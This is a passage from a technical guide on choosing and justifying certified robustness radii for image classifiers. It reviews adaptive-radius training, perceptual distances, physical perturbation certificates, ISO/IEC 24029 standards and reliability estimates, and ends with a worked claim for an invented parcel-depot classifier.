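| A separate radius for each image | An estimate of each image's class-changing distance | Nothing, since it is a training method | The estimate comes from the model itself |
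| Training that lets labels change | Correct labels for altered images | Nothing, for the same reason | The model supplies these labels too |
| A distance that depends on direction | The directions that lead to other classes, and how far away those classes begin | Nothing in itself, since it only defines which changes to test | The dataset may not contain the nearest image of another class |
| A learned distance | A network whose activations match human judgement | A constant prediction within that distance, for some classifiers | Very different pictures can be a small distance apart |
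| A set of physical changes | Measured limits, such as a largest angle | A constant prediction for the listed changes | Changes outside the list |

### A radius for each image

The certified radius differs from image to image, but developers usually require the same radius for all of them. A developer with a good estimate of the class-changing distance ε*(x) could require a larger radius for a clear image than for an ambiguous one.

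Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, tried this during training. Their method first trains on every image at 8/255 for a few passes through the data. After that, each CIFAR-10 image has its own L∞ radius ε, which the method updates once per pass:

1. Attack the image at ε plus 1.9 grey levels. If the network still gives the correct label, the larger radius becomes the target.
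2. Otherwise, attack at ε. If the network withstands this, ε stays the same.
3. Otherwise, the target is ε minus 1.9 grey levels.
4. Move ε a tenth of the way to the target, so by at most 0.19 grey levels.

The average radius settled at around 11 grey levels. With a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, up from 83.2% with training at a fixed 8/255, while accuracy under a 1,000-step attack at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet the effect depended strongly on the attack budget. The fixed training radius there was 16/255, and each attack targeted a random wrong class, which is easier to withstand than an attack that succeeds by causing any error.

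| Attack budget, ImageNet | Fixed radius | Adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

Balaji and colleagues wanted each radius to be as large as possible without reaching images of another class. They had no way to measure the distance to those images, so they used the distance at which an attack changes the network's prediction, which makes the method circular. If the network is too sensitive, its prediction changes well before the true class does, and the method shrinks the radius instead of correcting the weakness. An overly robust network keeps the same prediction even after the true class changes, so the method enlarges the radius and trains the network to be even less sensitive to that change. If the network predicted the same class for every input, the radius would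 grow on every pass for each image in that class.

The estimates still contain some information. Images with small radii often looked ambiguous to the researchers, and some visibly changed class at 8/255, such as a bird that came to look like a deer. Images with large radii kept their class even at 16/255. But the researchers judged a selection of images themselves and didn't ask independent raters.

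Later methods use more signals from the network itself. *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling* (Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues, 2025) sets the budget by combining the estimated distance to the network's decision boundary, its confidence, and how much its answers vary when parts of it are randomly switched off. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness than with a fixed budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) sets budgets by ranking images according to the network's confidence. All these signals can be wrong in the same way, because a network that misses a change of class may be both confident and consistent in its wrong answer. An independent estimate of ε*(x) needs a different guide model and people to label the results.

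### Training that lets the label change

In 2022, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, kept the L∞ ball but no longer required the same output for every image in it. They divide CIFAR-10 budgets into three ranges:

- **Low, 8/255:** people can't see the changes, and the label stays the same.
- **Middle, 16/255:** some attacked images keep their class, while others partly resemble another class.
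- **Large, 32/255:** the changes are obvious and often alter the class, so robustness here has no practical use.

They aimed for robustness in the middle range, where ordinary adversarial training works badly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each of four existing training methods. The attack, Square, searches at random and doesn't use the network's gradients.

| Training method | Unaltered, trained at 8/255 | Unaltered, trained at 16/255 | Attacked at 16/255, trained at 8/255 | Attacked at 16/255, trained at 16/255 |
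|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.12 | 64.93 | 26.47 | 32.25 |
| FAT | 84.36 | 75.27 | 25.07 | 29.47 |
| AWP | 80.47 | 71.63 | 28.51 | 24.16 |
| TRADES | 80.53 | 75.30 | 27.82 | 18.87 |

PGD, the standard method based on projected gradient descent, lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images and gained only 6 under attack. AWP and TRADES did worse against attacks of radius 16/255 when trained at that radius than when trained at 8/255.

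Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss to conflicting labels. At 16/255, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but ordinary training still requires the answer "frog". Conflicting labels probably explain only part of the loss. With *SORA* (2026), a newer training method, accuracy on unaltered images falls from 87.9% to 79.9% as the training budget rises from 4/255 to 8/255, and to 67.7% at 16/255. The human evidence so far shows a change of class within 8/255 for only 2–3% of CIFAR-10 images, which is too few to easily explain the first drop of eight points.

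Their remedy, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, starts with attacks at 4/255 and gradually raises the budget. Up to 12/255 it uses ordinary losses. From 12/255 to 16/255, it alternates between two kinds of training step:

- In one step, the attack is free to make the image look like another class. The target is a blend of the network's output for the original and its output for a version attacked at a larger budget, such as 24/255.
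- In the next, the attack must also keep the LPIPS distance from the original small, which should preserve the class. The target is the network's output for the original.

The original's share of the blend falls only from 100% to 80%. Suppose the network gives the original a 0.90 probability of being a frog and 0.05 of being a deer, and gives the heavily attacked version 0.20 and 0.70. The final target is then 0.76 for frog and 0.18 for deer. The network learns to give "frog" a lower probability, but not to switch to "deer". The network also supplies both sets of probabilities in the blend, so this method is as circular as the adaptive radii.

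Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes. These results are for a small network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | Square attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255, ordinary losses | 71.64% | 31.75% |
| Rising budget, ordinary losses | 77.16% | 32.01% |
| Rising budget, alternating losses | 80.24% | 31.16% |

Of the 8.6 points gained on unaltered images, 5.5 come from raising the budget gradually and 3.1 from the alternating losses. The complete method also beat AWP on a larger network, with 58.0% against 56.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. The method is a useful improvement in training, but the main tests at 16/255 used attacks that the team expected to preserve the class. They therefore don't show whether the network recognises a deer when an attack has turned an image of a frog into one of a deer.

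The *Supplementary Material* to the paper treats 8/255 as a budget within which the correct label on CIFAR-10 never changes, and supports this mainly with example pictures. Raters in Bartoldson and colleagues' study later contradicted this claim, and viewers in other studies often noticed such changes. Balaji and colleagues had already produced a counterexample in 2019 by turning a bird into a deer. A developer can therefore use the training method, but shouldn't cite its low range as evidence that the correct label stays the same.

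Contrast is a more useful guide for choosing radii. In the team's examples, high-contrast images keep their class at 16/255 and 24/255, while low-contrast ones lose it. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the team lowered the supposedly invisible budget to 4/255 because many of the images have low contrast. Contrast can be calculated without a classifier, so it could help set a radius for each image without the circularity. Researchers would first have to test with human raters how well contrast predicts the distance at which an image's class changes.

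### A distance that depends on direction

A third option is to penalise changes that lead towards another class and tolerate the rest. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, define the threat of a change δ to an image x as

max over u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u).

Here u is a unit vector that leads to another class, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is how far the image can move along u before its class changes. A change that goes straight to the boundary has a threat of at least 1.

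Random noise with an L2 length of 30 moves a 224 × 224 image only about 0.08 units along any one fixed direction. Even the largest movement along a million such directions would typically be about 0.4. If the class changes after 9 units in each direction, the noise has a threat below 0.05, while a deliberate change of length 9 can reach 1. These threat values match how people respond to the two kinds of change much better than L2 distances do. In the paper's example, noise, blur and stronger colours each alter a photograph of a rose hip by 240/255 in L∞ without changing its class, while a fourth change of the same size turns it into something else.

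Nobody knows the true boundaries, so in practice the directions come from training images of other classes. This avoids the circularity of relying on the model, but, as with class separation distance, the dataset may not contain the nearest image of another class. For example, one pen stroke can turn a 3 into a 5 but move it only slightly towards any 5 in the training set, because the other strokes of those 5s are in different places. The measure could then assign a low threat to a real change of class.

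The set of changes below a given threat is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. This makes it easy to bring a change that exceeds the threat limit back into the set, and Muthukumar and colleagues used this to adapt AutoAttack. If the adapted attack fails on an image, that does not certify that every change in the set would fail.

### Learned perceptual distances

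Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace pixel distance with a version of LPIPS,

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ lists a trained network's internal activations after rescaling. Their budget allows any change that keeps this distance below a bound, including small warps and shifts of colour that can be large in L2 or L∞.

To check the measure, they showed people two images for one second each, separated by a short blank, and asked whether the images were the same. They tested seven attacks at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. But a correlation between averages can hide large errors on individual images, and the study asked whether people could see a difference, not whether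 the image's class had changed.

They then trained networks against attacks within an LPIPS bound. The table compares one of these with ordinary L∞ training on CIFAR-10.

| Test | L∞ training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.8% | 71.6% |
| L∞ attack, 8/255 | 49.0% | 28.7% |
| Warping attack | 4.8% | 64.5% |
| All of four attack types (L∞, L2, warping, recolouring) | 1.0% | 27.8% |
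| Strongest perceptual attack, LPIPS 0.5 | 0.0% | 9.8% |

The perceptual method protects against a wider range of changes, including kinds not used in training, but loses much of the protection against L∞ attacks. These results all come from testing against attacks, so they don't certify robustness.

#### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS depends on a neural network, so an attacker can attack the distance as well as the classifier. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, took 30 photographs and moved each one as far as possible towards an unrelated picture while keeping it as close to the original in LPIPS as a slightly noisy copy. With one common version of LPIPS, the altered images were about 16 times as far from the originals in L2 as the noisy copies were, and looked very different from the originals.

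This failure is serious for certificates because a proof that covers every image within some LPIPS distance may also cover pictures like these, and the classifier then has to give them the original's label. Kettunen and colleagues reduced the factor from 16 to 3 by averaging LPIPS over random shifts, flips, and changes of scale and colour. They didn't ask people to name the contents of the altered pictures, so it is unknown how many actually changed class.

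The opposite failure is a ball that excludes harmless changes. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used sets of three images in which every rater agreed on which of two altered pictures was closer to a reference. They then changed the closer picture by at most 3.8 grey levels per pixel value, a change they could not see. This reversed LPIPS's ranking in 78% of the cases where LPIPS had agreed with the raters. For plain L2 distance, the figure was 24%, although L2 had agreed with the raters less often to begin with.

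Adversarial training can make such distances both more accurate and more robust. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP, a network that matches images with text, against L∞ changes of 4/255. On NIGHTS, a set of human similarity judgements, one version of the network's agreement with people rose from 85.1% to 91.1%, and from zero to 71.8% under attack. On an older set of small image patches, agreement under attack reached only 20.3%. These robustness results are again for particular attacks.

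#### What the existing proofs cover

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a perceptual distance with a proof. Its network f can't increase L2 distances, and its outputs all have length 1. If a reference image x is closer to x₁ than to x₀, that ranking can't reverse until x changes by at least

R = (d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

For example, if the two distances differ by 0.1 and the outputs for x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, R is 0.2. The numerator measures the margin by which x₁ wins, and the denominator bounds how fast a perturbation can reduce that margin.

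On NIGHTS, the version with the strongest result at the smallest radius agreed with people in 82.9% of cases. Its ranking was both correct and certified in 66.4% of cases at an L2 radius of 36/255, 44.9% at 72/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. DreamSim, the uncertified distance it imitates, agreed with people in 96.2% of cases, but in only 0.9% under an attack of length 2.0. The certified radii are small. If the images are 224 × 224 pixels, even a radius of 108/255 guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to about 0.28 grey levels.

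These certificates apply to the similarity ranking, not to an image classifier's label, and they measure changes to the image in ordinary L2. LipSim guarantees that a small pixel change produces a small change in its distance, but not that two images a small distance apart look alike. A network that gave every image the same output would satisfy the first guarantee, even though its distance between any two images would be zero. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the failure that Kettunen and colleagues found in LPIPS.

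Certificates for classifiers in LPIPS distance do exist. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives an image the label of the nearest stored example, or prototype, measured in the space of activations. LPIPS is the ordinary distance in that space, so simple geometry gives a certificate. If the nearest prototype is at distance a and the nearest one from another class is at distance b, the label can't change within

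(b − a) / 2.

With distances of 0.4 and 1.2, the certified LPIPS radius is at least 0.4. By the same formula, covering the bound of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 requires a gap of at least 1.0 between the distances, measured with the same version of LPIPS. An LPIPS radius is hard to interpret without knowing which network and weights were used to compute it. The proof shows that the classifier's label stays the same throughout the LPIPS ball, but whether that label is correct for every image in the ball still has to be checked. Better training can reduce this problem but not remove the need for the check, since a perfect distance measure would amount to a perfect classifier.

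### Sets of physical changes

A camera on a factory line may tilt by a few degrees, and its exposure may drift. A developer can measure the limits of both and ask for a proof that covers every angle or brightness within them. This replaces thousands of independent pixel changes with one or two numbers, which also makes the human test much easier. People can label an image at the two extreme angles and several in between, instead of searching thousands of dimensions for the worst change. The test is still necessary because rotation can change the correct label, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

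A proof can cover much larger changes in brightness when it has only one number to cover. Randomized smoothing normally adds separate noise to every pixel value, but it can instead draw one random number with standard deviation σ and add it to all of them. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies to that single number. With σ = 0.1 and a winning probability of 0.99, the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives 0.233, so the answer stays the same for any uniform brightness shift of less than 59 grey levels, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. With separate noise for each pixel value, the same σ and probability give an L2 radius of 0.233, which on a CIFAR-10 image covers a uniform shift of only about one grey level. But the brightness certificate covers only uniform shifts, so it doesn't cover a change to a single pixel.

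Rotation is harder because it requires interpolating pixel values, so two small rotations don't add up exactly to one larger one. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) handles this by rotating the image to many closely spaced angles. It bounds the L2 distance between the image at any angle in between and the nearest sample, then uses smoothing to certify a radius larger than that bound around every sample. On ImageNet, it reaches 30.4% certified accuracy for all rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. The rest of the images are misclassified or have no proof. The result doesn't cover larger rotations, a camera that tilts away from the scene, or an attacker who rotates the image and then freely edits its pixels.

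Sensor noise needs a different kind of limit because it is random and has no natural maximum. Noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has an L2 length of about 1.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image, so a norm certificate would need at least that radius to cover typical noise. Such a certificate is stronger than the task requires, since the noise isn't chosen to cause an error. If a classifier gives the correct answer on 3,000 independent noisy copies of an image, its error rate on that image under the same noise is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This estimate depends on the noise staying as measured, and it doesn't protect against someone who can choose the noise pattern.

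## Writing the chosen radius into a safety or security argument

An assurance argument sets out why people should believe a system is safe or secure enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "this underwater robot will keep a safe distance from the pipeline it inspects", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A good argument also records the reasons to doubt each step. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a notation in which any assumption that needs justifying becomes a side-claim with its own evidence.

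The certified radius ε belongs among these assumptions. Suppose the claim is that a classifier gives the correct label even after something has altered the image. It rests on four smaller claims:

1. The classifier labels the original image correctly.
2. Its prediction stays the same under every change up to ε.
3. The correct label also stays the same under every change up to ε.
4. Real alterations are no larger than ε.

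A certificate is evidence only for the claim that the model's prediction stays the same within the radius. Showing that the correct label also stays the same requires tests with people, and showing that real alterations fall within the radius requires measurements of the sensor or an analysis of the attacker. A larger ε makes it easier to argue that real alterations fall within the radius, but harder to argue that the correct label stays the same throughout it.

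### What the standards ask for

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish the 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which include certificates, and defines four terms that bear on the radius.

| Term | Meaning in Part 2 | Connection with a certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment | A norm ball is a small domain around one image |
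| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the input changes | A certificate proves this for one ball |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when the input changes | A model needs some of it to notice a change of class |
| Relevance | How much one input affects the output compared with the others | It may reveal a prediction that depends on the wrong pixels |

A domain can have concrete limits. In the standard's example of a face detector, faces must be at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible. Anyone who tests stability must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect to hold.

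The clause on stability also says that such a test relies on knowing the expected output beforehand, and recommends it for domains "where the expected answer is known to be similar". This is the label-preservation assumption, but the clause gives no way to check it or to choose the size of the domain. Another example in the standard requires a car photograph to keep the label "car" under every rotation of up to 5 degrees, without explaining why the limit is 5 degrees.

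Part 2 also lets a tester ask for the largest domain on which a network is stable. A page from BSI, the British standards body, similarly lists the "maximum stable space" as important for assessing robustness. On its own, this measure favours overly robust models.

Sensitivity could provide the balance, but one of the standard's notes reverses its meaning. According to the published note, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the change to the input is informative. This contradicts the definition the note accompanies and is probably an editing mistake. In the previous year's draft (ISO/IEC, 2022), a stable network ignores noise and a sensitive one responds to informative change. The draft wording is the better choice because it calls for tests of both properties.

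Two later clauses of Part 2 are titled "Checking separability" and "Measuring perturbation impact". However a developer checks separability, the distance between classes in a dataset is weak evidence that perturbations preserve an image's true label, because the dataset may not contain the closest image of another class.

Part 3 covers statistical methods, and its draft of 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". The draft calls for developers to describe the type, variability and intensity of these perturbations when they first plan the system, and to justify the description. They must also set and justify a pass mark before the assessment. For adversarial robustness, the draft suggests measuring the error rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", but it doesn't explain how to choose the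 maximum or how to check that perturbations up to that size leave the true label unchanged.

Some of the tests in the draft compare a model's outputs before and after a change and need no labels. A constant classifier would pass every stability test of this kind. However, the draft also includes guidance for developers to consider whether each perturbation should change the output. It describes datasets of minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the respect under study. A developer could use them to test for missed changes of class by including edits that alter the correct label and requiring the output to change accordingly.

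### A reliability estimate built from cells

Reliability engineers often want a single number, the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a way to estimate it from local robustness tests, and Dong and colleagues extended it to images and robots. They rely on the finding of Yang and colleagues that images of different classes in common datasets are at least 2r apart. The method has five steps:

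1. Estimate r from the dataset, and divide the space of inputs into cells small enough that each should contain only one true class.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in cell i, using data that represents how people will use the system.
3. Give each cell a correct label. If the cell contains known examples, use their label. If it is empty, classify random points from it and use the classifier's most common answer.
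4. Test random points from the cell to estimate λᵢ, the share of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
5. Weight each cell's failure rate by its expected use and add the results:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

In the main worked example, the inputs are points in a unit square. The smallest distance between classes was 0.004013, so the team used cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The average failure rate across cells was 0.30%. Weighting by expected use raised it to 0.49%, because the most heavily used part of the square is where the classes meet.

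The classifier's ordinary test error was 1.8%, nearly four times the estimate of 0.49%. If the test points represent expected use, this error directly estimates the same probability. Part of the gap may arise because the classifier helped label the empty cells, and so will usually agree with those labels. The published 97.5% upper bound, which is also 0.49%, looks too low too. It follows from the formula only if the figures listed as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.9%.

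#### When a cell contains two true classes

Suppose a cell has the label "A", but a share q of the inputs expected there truly belong to class B. The method estimates a failure rate of zero for a classifier that answers A throughout the cell, although its true rate is q. It estimates a rate of q for a perfect classifier, because it counts each correct answer of B as a failure. The method therefore ranks the overly robust classifier above the perfect one, even if a certificate replaces the random tests.

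The resulting error can be as large as the estimate itself. If cells like this receive 10% of expected inputs, and 5% of the inputs in them belong to the other class, a classifier that misclassifies all of these has a true failure rate 0.5 percentage points above the estimate, which was 0.49% in the worked example.

As a safeguard, Zhao and colleagues set a cell's failure rate to 100% if it contains known examples of two classes. But they choose cells too small to contain any two such examples from the existing dataset, so the safeguard can take effect only when new data arrives. Dong and colleagues suggest updating r as more labelled data comes in and redrawing the cells if r changes a lot. This helps with images that turn up in ordinary use but is less likely to reveal the unusual ones that an attacker would make.

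For images, there are far too many cells to test, so Dong and colleagues sampled L∞ balls around images, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Human tests by Tramèr and colleagues contradict the one-class assumption at the MNIST radius, and those by Sharif and colleagues cast doubt on it at the CIFAR-10 radius.

Random points in these balls rarely land on such changes, so the changes may have little effect on an estimate for ordinary use. This is hard to confirm when the estimate is tiny. Dong and colleagues report a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻²² for an adversarially trained network in the ball around one MNIST image. That figure is meaningful only if an even smaller share of the ball truly shows another digit, and they did not measure that share.

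The estimates for images also depend heavily on how the team samples and weights the balls. In their 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues estimate a failure probability of 3.7% for an MNIST network with a test error of 2.35%. The extended method gives 0.05% for a network with the same training and test errors.

A developer can still use the weighted sum to argue about reliability in ordinary use if separate evidence supports the cell labels. It doesn't support a security claim, because an attacker's inputs need not follow expected use. It also can't justify a radius, since it assumes that the radius is already small enough.

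#### From a classifier to a whole system

A sound estimate for a classifier isn't enough to determine whether the system is safe. Dong and colleagues trace how a misclassified object can lead their simulated underwater robot to plan a bad path and come too close to the equipment it is inspecting. They use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to work out how reliable the classifier has to be.

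*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that checks made before deployment can't guarantee safety on their own. One of its two reasons is that proofs don't scale to large networks, which is less true now that Hu and colleagues have certified a model with two billion parameters. The other, which still holds, is that a system may meet conditions nobody foresaw during development.

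One proposal adds a monitor that accepts a prediction only if the network's internal activity resembles its activity in recorded cases where it was right. The argument also has to include the monitor's rejection rate, because a monitor that rejected everything would be safe but useless. The guarantee is statistical and covers inputs drawn from the expected distribution, so an attacker might still find an image of another class that produces activity similar to that in the recorded cases.

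### Choosing and testing the radius

The following procedure produces the justification called for in the draft of Part 3. It also produces the evidence, for which the draft and Part 2's clause on stability give no method.

1. State whose label counts. It could be what careful members of the public see, what a trained specialist sees, or what really stood in front of the camera. Decide how many people will label each image, how large a majority is enough, and what happens to images they disagree about before any alteration.
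2. Bound the attacker or the sensor. List the alterations the system may meet and express each one in the norm and units of the certificate. Someone who can upload any file has no natural limit, so a bound on that attacker has to come from something else, such as a person who checks the images.
3. Measure visibility if the argument depends on someone noticing. Test people under the conditions in which they will really work.
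4. Search for label changes, class by class. For each image in a development set, try every other class as a target, using several guide models and a person with an image editor. Record the shortest change that the raters accept as a new class, and measure it in the saved file.
5. Set ε below the smallest credible ε*(x). A case is credible if the raters agreed on the original label and then agreed on a different one. Exclude a case only under a rule written before the search, and leave a margin for shorter changes that the search missed. Then fix ε.
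6. Certify the model at ε on separate test images. Use the same preprocessing and the same version of the model that the system will run.
7. Test for missed changes of class on fresh images, with the procedure already described for certified models. Search within ε, and also at larger distances, where people do start to see other classes.
8. Report certified accuracy and the results of the search together, for the same radius and the same kind of images.

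The test needs fresh images because the developer chose ε to be smaller than every credible change found in the development set. Searching those images again within ε would find no such change, even if labels often change within ε on other images.

The larger distances in step 7 matter for a similar reason. If ε is small enough, the raters will see no class changes inside the ball, so a test there can't show whether the model misses them. A test at two or four times the radius shows whether the model's prediction changes when the correct label does.

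Sometimes no choice of ε covers the attacker and also preserves every label. Suppose an attacker can change pixel values by up to 16/255, but the search finds a credible change of class at 6/255. The developer can certify a radius below 6/255, but needs another defence against larger changes, such as digitally signed image files, a second sensor or a human check. Raising ε to 16/255 would hide this gap in the argument.

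### A worked claim

The parcel depot in this example and all its figures are invented. A classifier reads photographs of parcels and assigns one of ten hazard labels. The correct label is the one that most trained handlers give. After a search on development images, the team fixes an L∞ radius of 2/255. It then tests the classifier on 10,000 new photographs and finds a certified accuracy of 70%.

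The team draws 300 of these photographs at random and searches each one for a change within 2/255 that would make most handlers choose a different label. It finds none. If the search could succeed on a share s of all the photographs, the probability of finding nothing in 300 would be (1 − s)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once s exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

so the 95% upper bound on s is about 1%. In the worst case, every photograph with a findable change is among the certified ones. At least 70% − 1% = 69% of the photographs then have a correct, certified prediction and no class change that this search can find.

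That result concerns these 10,000 photographs. A claim about future photographs must also allow for sampling error in the 70% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is at least 69.1% and s is at most 1.2%, each with 97.5% confidence, so the difference is at least 67.9% with at least 95% confidence.

A claim about a single class is much weaker. If the 300 photographs include 30 for each class, finding no change among the 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5% for that class. Reducing the bound to 1% for all ten classes would take about 3,000 photographs. The weaker bound can matter if one class, such as "explosive", carries most of the risk.

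If the team had found one change, the upper bound on s would have risen to about 1.6% and the supported claim would have dropped to 68.4%. If the team then reduced ε to exclude that photograph, it could not report zero changes in 300 and would have to test the new radius on a new sample.

#### Why the strength of the search matters

The calculation limits how often this search would succeed, which can be lower than the share of photographs for which a class change exists within ε. If s now stands for that share, and the search finds an existing change with probability d, then finding nothing in 300 photographs shows only that s × d is below 1%. The upper bound on s is therefore 1% divided by d.

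| Share of existing changes that the search finds | Upper bound on photographs whose class can change | Certified with no class change, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 69.0% |
| 42% | 2.4% | 67.6% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 60.1% |
| 2% | 50% | 20% |
| 1% | 99% | No useful claim |

The 42% is the success rate of Tramèr and colleagues' automated search (37% of images) divided by that of their hand editing (88%), both on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. It assumes that the hand editor missed nothing. Gaziv and colleagues found that random noise does far worse, so a team that searched with it could easily be in one of the bottom two rows.

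The team can estimate d by planting known cases. A person who takes no part in the search edits some development images until raters see a different class, and records the size of each edit. The team then runs its search on the originals with a budget just large enough for those edits. If the team finds a class change for 24 of 30 images, d is about 80% for changes of this kind. The true figure may be lower, because the planted cases include only changes that somebody could find.

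A varied search on 300 photographs is better evidence than a search on 30,000 photographs with one weak guide model, because no number of photographs can make up for a search that misses a whole type of change.

### Wording the claim

The depot's team also edited its 300 photographs within 8/255, four times the certified radius. Handlers chose a new label for 40 of them, and the classifier gave that new label for 28. A sound claim reports this result too:

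> The classifier labelled 70% of 10,000 test photographs correctly with a certificate at an L∞ radius of 2/255. The correct label is the one that most trained handlers chose. A search of 300 randomly drawn photographs, using three guide models and a human editor, found no change within 2/255 that altered the handlers' label. In an earlier trial, the same search method found 24 of 30 planted changes. With 95% confidence, at least 69% of the test photographs are certified and have no label-altering change within 2/255 that this search would find. Within 8/255, handlers relabelled 40 of the 300 photographs, and the classifier missed 12 of these changes. The claim does not cover stickers, blur, rotation or pixel changes above 2/255.

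An overstated version of the same results might read:

> The classifier is provably correct on 70% of photographs under any imperceptible attack.

The certificate proves that the prediction is constant within the radius, but the evidence that the prediction is correct comes from people and a search. The team never measured which changes are imperceptible, and a rotation too slight to notice can change many pixel values by more than 2/255. The sentence also generalizes from one test set to photographs in general. Replacing "any imperceptible attack" with "attacks at the standard radius" would be no better, because the fact that a radius is customary is not evidence that labels stay correct within it.

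A reviewer can find most weaknesses in such a claim by asking these questions:

- Whose answer counts as correct, and how many images did the team exclude because people disagreed?
- Which norm and which pixel scale does the radius use, and does it apply before or after standardisation?
- What evidence supports this radius, apart from its use in earlier papers?
- Did the team fix the radius before it saw the test results?
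- Who searched for label changes, with which guide models and for how long, and what share of planted changes did they find?
- Did the raters work without knowing the original label or the model's prediction?
- What are the certified accuracy and the number of photographs searched for the class whose errors matter most?
- How would a classifier that always gives the same answer score on each reported measure?
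- Does the deployed system use the same arithmetic as the certified one? (The draft of Part 3 recommends testing robustness again after a change of arithmetic.)
- Does the system compute a certificate for each image that arrives, or does the argument rely on an average over a test set?
- What protects the system from alterations larger than ε?
- If someone finds a credible change of class within ε next year, who will withdraw or revise the claim?
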